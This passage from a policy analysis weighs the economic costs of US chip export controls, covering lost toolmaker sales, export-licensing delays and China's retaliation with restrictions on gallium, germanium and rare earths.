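Supporters and opponents of the controls largely agree that American toolmakers lose business to foreign rivals when allied rules are weaker. CSIS's study of "design-out" argues that foreign toolmakers have used the gap between American and allied rules to win Chinese customers. Two American toolmakers that would gain from looser rules, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. But McGuire (2025), who wants tighter rules, also told Congress that weaker Dutch and Japanese controls "shift market share away from American firms". The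 CSIS study recommends fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join, while McGuire wants allies to match the American rules. SemiAnalysis, which also favours strict controls, calls the toolmakers' complaints about harm to their business "far overblown".

Some reported losses also reverse earlier gains from the controls. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), wrote that the American chipmaker Qualcomm would lose 60 million sales in 2024 because Huawei had switched to its own phone chips. But Huawei had been buying many of Qualcomm's chips only because the 2020 rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's own designs. Qualcomm lost that business when SMIC learned to make a replacement.

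The controls have put South Korean companies in a particularly difficult position. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China that use American tools, and they had standing permission to import more. Washington cancelled that permission in August 2025 and replaced it with approvals that last a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A year later, Reuters reported that both companies had been testing etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, for their Chinese plants in case Washington cut off their access to American tools. Both companies denied this, and Reuters' sources said the companies had not decided whether to use the machines widely.

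If the report is right, this is worse for the United States than an ordinary lost sale, because Chinese toolmakers' biggest handicap was a lack of good factories to practise in, and Samsung and SK Hynix are among the best memory makers in the world. Outside China, however, fear of American rules is pushing chipmakers away from Chinese equipment. TrendForce relays reports that TSMC has excluded it from its newest production lines, and that Samsung and SK Hynix are installing a smaller share of machines from Mattson, a Chinese-owned supplier. American toolmakers are among those that stand to gain.

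### Licences that arrive too late

American companies also lose sales that the government never decided to block, because licences take so long to process. The Commerce Department took an average of 62 days to process an export licence in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, although it handled nearly 20 percent fewer applications. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China (Fortune, 2025). Two thirds had been waiting at least three months for a licence, and nearly a third for one to two years.

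Zheng reports that 82 percent of surveyed companies were waiting for permission to sell products for which foreign suppliers offer comparable alternatives. Because of licensing delays, 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 percent to other foreign ones. Imran Khalid, in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), calls the licensing system a subsidy to Beijing's own suppliers, though he advises readers to treat the survey as a complaint rather than a neutral audit.

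Those percentages probably come from only eleven companies, since each is a whole number of elevenths, rounded (nine elevenths is 82 percent, eight is 73 percent and six is 55 percent). If so, eight companies had lost sales to Chinese rivals, which is enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Seth reports in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* that nearly half of the 175 respondents to a larger survey by the same council said American export controls and sanctions had affected them.

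CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found much the same among 31 technology exporters in early 2026. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and 54 percent had lost business. The median wait was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 for the others. Philip Luck and Kate Koren, who ran the survey, sent it through industry associations and warn that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

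For products with foreign equivalents, the licensing system may well be counterproductive, because delaying a license protects nothing and sends business to a competitor. But neither survey provides much evidence about Nvidia's best chips or EUV machines, for which Chinese buyers have no equivalent. Luck and Koren consider the delays mainly an administrative problem that more staff and enforced deadlines could fix. Washington could make those changes without loosening any control that works.

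### What China's retaliation won

China has answered American controls with restrictions of its own. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. In July it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In August Intel abandoned a $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese regulators had not approved it. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* treats all three as moves to disrupt the American chip industry. A day after Washington issued its December 2024 rules, Beijing banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

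The rare-earth restrictions were more powerful, because carmakers and weapons makers can't easily do without rare-earth magnets. China introduced them in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China paused the wider restrictions for a year. It has since extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and that this suspension now runs until January 27. China still forbids exports of such goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

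In return, Washington suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's latest extension, the suspension ends on the same day as China's rare-earth pause. The rule was meant to close a gap in the Entity List, so China's retaliation weakened the controls as well as raising their economic cost.

Not all of this retaliation was a response to chip controls. China imposed the April 2025 restrictions two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and it had already cut rare-earth exports in 2010. It would probably have used rare earths in a tariff war even if the United States had never restricted chips. The chip controls better explain the measures on gallium and germanium. The October 2025 expansion came less than two weeks after the rule on listed organisations' subsidiaries, so that rule is the most likely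 trigger, although the two governments were also fighting over tariffs then.

In the October exchange, the United States gave up a new rule and China paused the measures it had taken in response, which left the United States roughly where it had been in September. Chinese chipmakers were no better off than if the United States had never issued the rule, so the exchange made the controls less effective but not counterproductive. Retaliation would make the controls backfire only if China won more than the withdrawal of the measure that provoked it.

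The U.S. decision in July 2025 to allow H20 sales to China again may be such a case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it was part of a trade for rare-earth magnets, which China had restricted in response to tariffs. If he was right, the United States loosened a chip control to repair damage from its trade policy. The harm would then come from the tariffs rather than the chip controls, but the episode showed Beijing that it can use rare earths as leverage to get chips.
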